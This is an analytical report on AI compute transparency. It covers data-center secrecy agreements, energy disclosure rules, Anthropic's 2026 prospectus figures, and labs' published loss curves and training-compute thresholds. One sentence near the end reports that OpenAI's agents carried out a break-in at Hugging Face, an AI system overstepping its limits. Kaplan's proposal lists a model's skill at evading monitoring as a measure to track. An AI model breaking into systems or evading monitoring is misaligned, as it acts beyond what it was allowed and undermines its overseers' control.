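The most straightforward reason for secrecy is to keep land prices down. Once a seller knows who wants the land, "the price goes up exponentially", a Visa executive said in Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. This justifies secrecy only until the company has secured the site. Larry Padora, a Pennsylvania county commissioner who signed an NDA, told Huangpu that everybody knew the user was Amazon once the deed was recorded. Deeds don't always name the user. In Tucson, for example, the buyer was Beale. The county was the seller there, so residents would have benefited from a higher price.

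Companies and officials also say they need privacy to bargain. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana's economic development agency, said companies wouldn't share their plans without NDAs. Those plans are easier to negotiate in private, but a developer that talks to many counties knows what each has offered, while the counties don't know one another's offers. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, secured a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the whole deal online, including its water and power agreements, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). One case doesn't show that every company would accept those terms. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, but Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise at an Ohio hearing.

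Wes Cummins, chief executive of the data-center developer Applied Digital, gave Michigan Public a different main reason for NDAs, securities law. His company's shares trade publicly, so an unannounced campus can count as inside information, and an NDA helps keep officials from unknowingly breaking insider-trading rules. That problem ends when the company announces the project. Applied Digital's first NDAs for a 300-megawatt campus in Boyce, Louisiana, date from December 2024. A local board approved the deal in April 2026, and the state announced it in May. Applied Digital could have announced the project before the vote. Securities law also doesn't explain why officials and the company refused in June, after the announcement, to release the project's environmental study.

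Security is a good reason to hide floor plans and guard schedules, but the four facts residents need would add little to what an attacker can already learn from satellite images and permits.

Developers say they must protect their customers' secrets, and many have signed NDAs with the technology companies that will use their buildings. Google has argued that NDAs protect its designs and infrastructure strategy. But a customer can keep its designs secret without hiding its name, which often appears in public filings anyway. For example, a Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation filing for a San Antonio data center lists an Amazon company as the owner, along with the building's cost ($65 million), floor area and construction dates.

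### What one power figure tells a rival

A rival lab can read the same filings as the neighbors. In August 2025, Beale and the local utility told Arizona's utility regulator that Project Blue would have 286 megawatts by 2028. If the site needs 1.2 to 1.4 watts in total for every watt that reaches its computers, its IT power would be between 204 and 238 megawatts. The low end is enough for about 140,000 H100s, at about 1,450 watts each including their share of other equipment. The high end would be enough for the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s if the chips were as efficient as those in Epoch AI's forecast for a Google building due in 2028, which works out to about 3,800 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

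The rival's estimate would therefore span a more than sixfold range, and the rival still wouldn't know whether the chips were for training or for customers. The switch to air cooling added to the uncertainty because, the Arizona Daily Star reported, the company said total power would stay the same but less of it would go to computing. Reserved power can also greatly exceed actual use. SOMO's *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* cites research finding that Dutch data centers use only about a third of the grid capacity they reserve.

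The dates in the filing are more useful to a rival than the megawatts. The utility planned to start supplying power in May 2027, and the load would grow over 18 months, so the site probably wouldn't reach full power until late 2028. A power figure reveals more about a lab like SpaceXAI, which has most of its compute at a few sites of its own, than about one that rents from several cloud companies.

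### State bills

Most of the industry's reasons for secrecy stop applying once a company has secured its land, which supports a deadline on secrecy rather than a total ban. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposes a blanket ban on NDAs but has suggested limiting how long they last or which topics they cover.

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to ban these agreements, but by August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Miller attributes the failures partly to opposition from business groups. Delaware's *Senate Bill 312* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would cover data centers that use, or could use, at least 100 megawatts. The sites in Boyce and Tucson are both far above that threshold.

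The bills differ most in their penalties. Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026) would void the agreements and require the government to disclose them. New Jersey's bill, which passed the state Senate in October, would also stop local authorities from approving a project whose developer had used one, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). Pennsylvania's House voted 171–31 to limit a tax exemption to data centers that pledge not to use NDAs, and in August the governor banned them at agencies he oversees. Losing a permit or a tax break would probably deter a developer more than losing a contract it never expected to enforce in court.

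Wisconsin's bill, which failed in March 2026 according to BillTrack50, would have exempted agreements meant solely to protect trade secrets. That exemption makes sense for cooling designs, but a company could try to claim that it also covers a site's power use.

A ban on NDAs doesn't force officials to tell residents anything. Wisconsin Watch also found secrecy in the three large projects that had no NDAs. Pima County's 90-day rule deals with this better because it sets a deadline for giving the public the details.

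### The EU's energy database

The EU collects the figures that residents want but doesn't publish them for individual sites. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use, water use and related measures to a European database every year. The public can see only totals and averages for the EU and its member countries.

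A 2024 regulation tells the European Commission and national governments to keep confidential "all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) revealed that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked for the clause. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* reports that the final text differs from the industry's proposal by only a couple of words, and that the trade group Video Games Europe also lobbied for the change.

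AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* quotes an industry submission in which DigitalEurope warned of "access requests from competitors and NGOs". The concern about competitors has some merit for annual energy use, which reveals more than peak power does. For example, a site with a 100-megawatt peak could use at most 876 gigawatt-hours a year. If it reported using 700, a rival could work out that it ran at about 80% of its peak on average, which suggests how heavily customers used it. But this doesn't justify hiding a site's water use or peak power.

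Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause may also violate the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on public access to environmental information. A month after their investigation appeared, members of the European Parliament demanded that the Commission scrap the clause, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. Even the published totals are incomplete, because many operators don't report at all (Jahangir, 2026).

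### The American energy survey

The United States has no equivalent database. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, started three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy sources, electricity use and servers of at least one data center. A company could decline, or answer only for its most efficient site, so the pilots will be better for testing the questions than for measuring national demand.

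Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked for a mandatory survey that month. Their letter, which Warren's office published, cited an estimate that data centers will cause about half the growth in American power demand between 2025 and 2030. The agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied in April that it planned to develop a mandatory survey, with public notice and a comment period.

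Companies could object during the comment period. In early 2024, cryptocurrency miners sued over an emergency EIA survey of their electricity use, which had skipped the comment period. The agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had collected. A mandatory data-center survey would help grid planners even if the agency published only regional totals, but residents would still need figures for individual sites.

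### The November 2026 ballot

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-center construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution.

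Secrecy was probably only part of the cause. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, and disclosing a deal doesn't remove the other objections. Residents of West Feliciana still worry about water, power and noise, even though they can read the whole deal.

Some developers nevertheless think secrecy loses them support. David Tolson, chief executive of DBT Data, said at a Bisnow event that his company won over a community that had rejected five earlier projects whose developers wouldn't name the user or give other key details. Tolson has an interest in telling that story, but residents elsewhere describe the same problem. In Boyd County, Kentucky, where officials had known about a proposed campus for months before the public did, residents said the secrecy made it hard to believe anything the developer or the officials told them.

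## What stock-market filings reveal: Anthropic's prospectus

In the fall of 2026 Anthropic wanted to sell shares, so it published compute figures that no AI law required. A company that offers shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Most of that document is the prospectus, which must include every material fact, meaning any fact that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company that spends more than half its revenue on compute therefore has to discuss compute in its prospectus.

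Investors can sue a company, its directors and the banks selling its shares if the prospectus is misleading on a material point. The figures in Anthropic's prospectus therefore deserve more trust than those in OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's capacity, which was not subject to the same liability. SEC staff review drafts and ask questions, but they don't vouch for the result. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

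Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. On October 1, Reuters reported details from the draft about a loan from the chip company Broadcom (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26 and added its third-quarter results on November 2. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, raising about $79 billion before fees.

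### What Anthropic spends

Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The first-half total was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), so the first quarter must have cost about $3.3 billion. Third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure was $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (TMTPost, 2026).

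| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.3 billion | about 70% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

In the third quarter, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company blamed this mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost much more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

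The October version had stopped at the profitable second quarter, and some critics accused Anthropic of hiding the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that 26 days was too short to prepare quarterly accounts to the required standard. He predicted that the next amendment would include the third-quarter accounts, which it did five days later.

Accounting rules also revealed roughly how Anthropic divides its compute, because a company must report the cost of serving customers separately from the cost of research and development. Most of the $8.9 billion spent on compute went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion,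 or 27% of the total. It also gives $9.7 billion for research compute, which can't be right if all the compute cost $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion may include salaries and other research costs.

### Why the quoted totals differ

Forlini reported that Anthropic had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. That range combines $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027 with $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Global Data Center Hub explains that Anthropic left the second amount out of its table of commitments because it was only an estimate for Google's TPU chips. Kahn included chip leases and reached a total of up to $750 billion. Mowshowitz's total was roughly $800 billion.

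Anthropic had left the total blank in October. Its tables listed purchase commitments and leases at June 30 and then deals signed later, but these overlapped, so readers couldn't add them up. The November 2 amendment filled the blank with $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The $542–567 billion range is therefore out of date, though most of the difference probably comes from what each total counted rather than from contracts signed in the week between them. Google's cloud contract, for example, grew only from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two versions.

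EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about $447.5 billion of the new total falls in the period through 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Contracts that Anthropic can cancel, or that start only if certain conditions hold, make up $213.8 billion, or 24% of the total. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under compute arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which would bring the total to just over $1 trillion.

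The most useful figure for a forecaster is the $69.8 billion that Anthropic must pay in the 12 months after September 30 under contracts it has already signed. Its third-quarter compute spending came to about $40 billion at an annual rate, so these contracts point to a large increase within a year. Some of them require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, which makes them better evidence than the compute targets that OpenAI has given investors.

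### Suppliers and the plan for its own data centers

Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Kahn puts the commitments to these four companies at $389.9 billion at least, which leaves about $269 billion for the first three. Smaller suppliers include the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips, and uses its own software to assign work among them.

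Anthropic is also setting up dedicated data centers under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the chips. One set of five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion, excluding interest, according to Forlini. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, solely to cover the rent on chips leased from Broadcom.

This arrangement explains why Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. That figure excludes $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by June 30 but that hadn't started. Anthropic secures buildings first and chips later, and the first Direct site opened this year. Press coverage of these plans in June was much less complete, describing more than a dozen preliminary leases totaling over a gigawatt (Austin Globe, *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*).

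According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic also disclosed that some of its power and data-center contracts run for 20 years and that some planned sites will burn natural gas to generate their own electricity. Neighbors of those sites would want to know this, but it doesn't help them much without the addresses.

### What the prospectus leaves out

The prospectus covers money well and engineering hardly at all.

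| Fact | What Anthropic disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| Total chips | No count |
| Chip types | Four families, without the number of each |
| Locations | No list of sites |
| Power | Contract lengths, and a guarantee of up to $500 million for one supplier's power purchases |
| Training-run size | No FLOP figures |
| Compute allocation | Approximate split in dollars between research and customers |
| Spending | Quarterly cost |
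| Future orders | $895.4 billion, with some dates and suppliers |

A company must attach its important contracts to the registration statement, but an SEC rule lets it, without asking permission first, black out terms that it keeps confidential and considers immaterial. SEC staff can later ask for the full text and make the company restore anything it shouldn't have removed. California's SB 53 gives officials no comparable way to contest a lab's redactions.

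Anthropic used the rule heavily. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the redactions covered the price of each pod (a group of chips that works as one unit), the capacity thresholds that trigger Amazon's funding, and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. Readers could have calculated how many chips Anthropic was getting from the pod price and the contract total, so redacting the price allowed Anthropic to publish its spending without revealing its chip count.

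Anthropic blamed expensive compute for its third-quarter loss, so chip prices are arguably material. But investors probably need to know only how much prices affect profits, which Anthropic told them. Publishing each supplier's price list would weaken Anthropic and its suppliers in their next negotiations.

### What other companies' filings disclose

A lab can't control what its suppliers and landlords have to tell their own investors. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, when Anthropic had not yet published a prospectus.

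SpaceX's prospectus was one of the most informative. According to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 in Memphis, and that either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice. The prospectus thus revealed who was using the data center, which satellite images can't show. It also showed that xAI could no longer use all of its best-known cluster, so an estimate of xAI's compute that counted every chip owned by its parent, SpaceX, would have been too high.

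The fee also implies a rough price for compute. Colossus 1's published power figure is 300 megawatts. If all of that supplied H100s, at Epoch AI's figure of 1,450 watts each, the site would hold about 207,000 of them. With GB200s instead, it would hold about 359,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing the monthly fee by 730 hours and by those chip counts gives an hourly price per H100-equivalent of $8.30 for H100s and $4.80 for GB200s. Both are far above the $1.80 or so that OpenAI's 2025 spending implied, though the calculation assumes that the fee covers only this site.

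CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to AI companies, disclosed more in its March 2025 prospectus. It reported having more than 250,000 Nvidia chips in 32 data centers at the end of 2024, using about 360 megawatts. That works out to about 1,440 watts per chip, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for an H100. CoreWeave also reported that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue and that OpenAI had signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion. CoreWeave has good reason to advertise its chip count because its customers rent chips, whereas Anthropic's customers buy access to a model and have little use for that number.

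Nvidia's 2026 annual report is much vaguer. Nvidia estimated that one unnamed AI research company accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through purchases by Nvidia's other customers. Shareholders can see from this that Nvidia depends on the company, but forecasters get no number to work with.

### From $9.9 billion to a number of chips

Spending converts to chips in the same way as it did for OpenAI. The third quarter had 92 days, or 2,208 hours, so:

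average H100-equivalents = $9.9 billion ÷ (price per H100-equivalent-hour × 2,208 hours)

The answer depends almost entirely on the assumed price. Anthropic's statement about short-term compute separates $5.0 billion of expensive compute from the other $4.9 billion, which allows a better calculation than using a single price.

| Assumed price per H100-equivalent-hour | Average H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
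| $1.50 for everything | 3.0 million |
| $1.80 for everything | 2.5 million |
| $2.50 for everything | 1.8 million |
| $1.80, but $3.60 for short-term compute | 1.9 million |
| $1.80, but $4.80 for short-term compute | 1.7 million |
| $1.80, but $8.30 for short-term compute | 1.5 million |

The last two rows use the prices implied by the SpaceX deal, which would cost $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate. Anthropic probably counts the deal as short-term, given its 90-day notice period, and in that case it would make up three quarters of Anthropic's short-term spending. An average of 1.5 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents is therefore a reasonable range, and the lower half is more plausible. Some of the $9.9 billion must also have paid for things other than chips, such as storage, which would lower the estimate further.

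Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025 was 1.19 million, so Anthropic's compute has grown, but perhaps by much less than its spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, found that the company's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These growth rates are a good guide to how much the labs are willing to pay, but they overstate the growth in chips when a lab buys in a hurry at high prices, as Anthropic did this summer.

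The range also casts doubt on some forecasts of Anthropic's power capacity. It corresponds to 1.8 to 2.9 gigawatts at the end-of-2025 ratio of about 850 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, drawing on reporting by The Information, forecast 5 gigawatts for 2026. To reach that, Anthropic would need to roughly double its capacity in the last few months of the year, unless the forecast includes capacity that is under contract but not yet running.

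### Suppliers that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that these companies might put their own computing needs first. It also warned that they might "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements, and that this insight could shape their competitive strategies.

Google knows how many TPUs it provides to Anthropic, where they are, when the next batch arrives and what they cost, because it signed the contract. These are largely the facts Anthropic withheld from the public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, knows the same things about Colossus 1. The redactions keep these details from smaller labs, academics and forecasters, but two of Anthropic's strongest competitors each already know some of them.

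A warning in a prospectus isn't evidence that anyone has misused the information. Lawyers list almost anything that could go wrong, since a company that disclosed a risk is harder to sue over it. Cloud contracts normally restrict what a supplier may do with customer data, and a Google salesperson who passed a customer's orders to Google DeepMind would put Google's cloud business at risk. Each supplier also sees only some of Anthropic's information, and Anthropic reduces that share by spreading its work over several suppliers.

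Still, these limits depend on contracts and internal discipline, and nobody outside the companies can check whether they are followed. Even without a breach, a supplier's executives learn something from a contract, because they have to approve the chips, buildings and loans it requires. When Anthropic or its suppliers claim that publishing a rough chip count would help competitors, it is fair to ask which competitors don't already know it. Google could still use a total to learn about the capacity that Anthropic gets from Amazon and SpaceX, so publishing one would help a rival somewhat, but less than the claim suggests.

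### What regulators and forecasters get

Forecasters get the most from these filings. Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic has to report every quarter, so forecasters will be able to follow its spending over time without relying on leaks. They can also check other estimates against the filings. Hutcheson (2026) used Anthropic's expansion as a case study in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* and argued that a shortage of money is unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute from growing.

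Regulators can use the same figures as a rough check on what a lab reports in confidence, but they can't identify individual training runs from spending. Suppose Anthropic had 1.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter and used 70% of them for research at 40% utilization. Those research chips could have performed about 4 × 10^27 FLOP that quarter, forty times the threshold of 10^26 in California's law. A lab could therefore leave a very large run out of its reports without its research spending looking unusual.

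The requirement to disclose material risks can reveal facts that compute rules don't cover. In the November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating its progress, a threshold that triggers extra precautions under its safety policy. Readers concerned about safety have reason to watch that sentence more closely than the spending totals. But Anthropic worded it for shareholders, and materiality depends on what matters to the share price, so a risk that falls mostly on the public might not have to be disclosed.

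Filings also reveal less about a lab that belongs to a much larger company. Anthropic's compute bill is material to investors because it is Anthropic's largest expense. Google DeepMind's costs are included in the accounts of a far larger company, which can satisfy its shareholders with broad totals. Epoch AI therefore still has to guess DeepMind's share of Google's chips, even though Google's parent company has been public since 2004.

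Private labs don't have to publish any of this. OpenAI has submitted a confidential draft prospectus, according to PitchBook (2026), but it can postpone or abandon the sale and keep the draft private. Unless it publishes a prospectus, outsiders must rely on what it chooses to announce, what leaks and what its suppliers disclose. Figures from such sources can fall well short of a company's own. In early September, Parekh relayed a press figure of $517 billion for Anthropic's compute deals. Eight weeks later, Anthropic's own total was $895.4 billion. The gap came partly from new contracts and partly from a wider definition, but before the prospectus outsiders could not have known how much came from each.

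## Labs publishing their own compute figures in 2026

Securities law required Anthropic to publish its spending. In the same few months, Anthropic and OpenAI also volunteered technical figures, including some that labs had long kept secret. They did so mainly because of a debate about "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI models. In September 2026, Amodei called on the leading labs to slow down together, which they can't do without agreeing on what to measure.

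### Anthropic's research shares

On September 17, a few days after Amodei's appeal, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it can oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. In one week of July, about 6% of its research compute went to safety work and about 12% to AI-driven research. Wheatley reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

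Outsiders couldn't convert these percentages into amounts of compute when Anthropic published them, but its prospectus made that possible within seven weeks. If Anthropic had 1.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter and used 70% of them for research, as in the earlier example, safety work would have had about 80,000 H100-equivalents and AI-driven research about 160,000. Both numbers are probably a little high, because July was the first month of the quarter and Anthropic was adding chips quickly.

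A single week's share can also mislead. Suppose a lab uses 6 of every 100 research chips for safety, then doubles its research chips to start a large training run. The safety share falls to 3%, although the safety team has as many chips as before. Readers would need a regular series, with amounts as well as shares, to know whether a lab had cut its safety research or just expanded other research.

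### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed the loss as a measure that labs could compare and use in shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing it gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared standards was more urgent.

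During pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Loss measures how well it does this on text that it didn't train on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation, which starts from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the losses on the individual tokens are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the average loss is 1.03. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls this average loss log-perplexity.

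GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI said that a model at about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability a model gives the correct token from 37% to 47%.

The research nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, fitted a trend to the 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's loss to 0.76, compared with about one year at the new rate. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which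 OpenAI would reach five or six months after 0.76 at the new rate.

The curve plots loss against the date and doesn't show how much compute any model used, so readers can't tell whether the steep fall came from larger training runs or better methods. OpenAI's 2023 graph for GPT-4 at least gave relative compute. Raschka said he would love to see the new curve with FLOP on the horizontal axis.

It is also unclear how much of the curve's shape is real. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own code and acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), doubts it. Mowshowitz does mention a concern about the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the values for a text add up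 to 900 over 1,000 tokens, for a loss of 0.90. A tokenizer that splits the same text into 950 longer tokens would give a loss of about 0.95 for equally good predictions. If OpenAI didn't correct for such a change, the curve would understate progress in 2024 and make the acceleration in 2026 look sharper than it was.

Even when loss is measured perfectly, the model with the lower loss isn't always the more accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Overconfidence can raise the loss sharply. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9 to its total loss, as much as ten tokens at 50%.

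### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits. Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Anthropic used its capability index to illustrate this with OpenAI's models, as the Japanese site oaoage summarizes in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

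| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss as one another and scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also warned that a lab could shift its loss by changing how it trains or how it formats the test. He added that a limit on loss would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He would track several measures together, including a model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

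Each lab measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. A rival can learn how quickly a competitor is improving and roughly what is coming next, but it can't use OpenAI's 0.76 to work out whether its own model is better. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

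### Most Claude models under 10^26

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute the company used for training. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far fewer. The Chinese site IT之家 reported his statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong discussion that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

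"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, thought the statement was consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Outsiders still have to guess which models exceeded that threshold.

Even so, the statement is very useful to forecasters. Suppose Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and gives the estimate its least certain grade, whose 90% interval extends 31-fold in each direction, from about 10^25 to 9 × 10^27 FLOP. If forecasters then learn that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP, the range shrinks from nearly a thousandfold to tenfold.

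Forecasters who overestimate a lab's training compute also underestimate how much its methods have improved. Suppose that matching a lab's latest model with the old methods would have taken 200 times its predecessor's compute. A forecaster who thinks the lab used 50 times as much compute will credit better methods with a fourfold gain. If the lab really used eight times as much, better methods produced a 25-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, compute's share of the total gain falls from 74% to 39%, which makes methods the larger cause. A shortage of chips or electricity would then slow progress over the next few years less than the forecaster had thought.

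McCandlish similarly said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. He said progress could speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

The error is easy to make because labs' budgets are growing fast, about fourfold a year at Anthropic by Epoch AI's estimate. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $130 million at $1.80 an hour. That is a little over 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most research compute evidently goes to work other than any one model's final run.

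### What it means for the thresholds

The laws in California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, and most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below that. California's SB 53 still covers Anthropic if the company has trained even one model above the threshold. But it requires a published report at release only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could legally have released most of its 2026 models without one.

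McCandlish also said that, because of this threshold, the rules didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out in July. Outsiders can't check that claim, because OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of its recent models.

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called a threshold of 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks its training is more efficient. If he is right, rivals that need more compute for equally good models already exceed 10^26, so a lower threshold would mostly add Claude models. He also acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' training compute. A company is more believable when it recommends a rule likely to burden itself, but claiming superior efficiency is also good advertising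 for a newly listed company.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws largely assumed that more advanced models would come from larger pretraining runs. Reinforcement learning weakened that assumption, and efficient training has now weakened it further.

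McCandlish suggests that regulators look beyond single training runs to what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Regulators could also consider a lab's total research compute. It would be harder to keep that total below a threshold, since Anthropic probably uses many times 10^26 FLOP on research each quarter.

### The case for publishing training compute

Three days after McCandlish's statement, the research publication Our World in Data called for rules requiring labs to publish the compute used to train each model. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and that Amodei had written that the public deserves to know what is going on. They argue that training compute is an easy place to start because labs already have the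 numbers and could release them immediately, whereas reporting security incidents might require new systems.

They compare the present to the Industrial Revolution. Growth from longer working hours had an obvious ceiling, since a day has only 24 hours, while growth from better machines didn't. Someone living through it would have needed to know which kind was happening to guess how far growth would go. For AI, more compute is like longer hours, and know-how is like better machines.

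Outsiders don't have the data to do this for AI, since estimates can be off thirtyfold and half the notable models have no estimate. The gaps are worst among the leading models, where the figures matter most. Ritchie found that none of these models had a figure from its developer, and that almost none from the past year had even a rough estimate. EU regulators are better placed, because developers must report their larger models to the AI Office in confidence.

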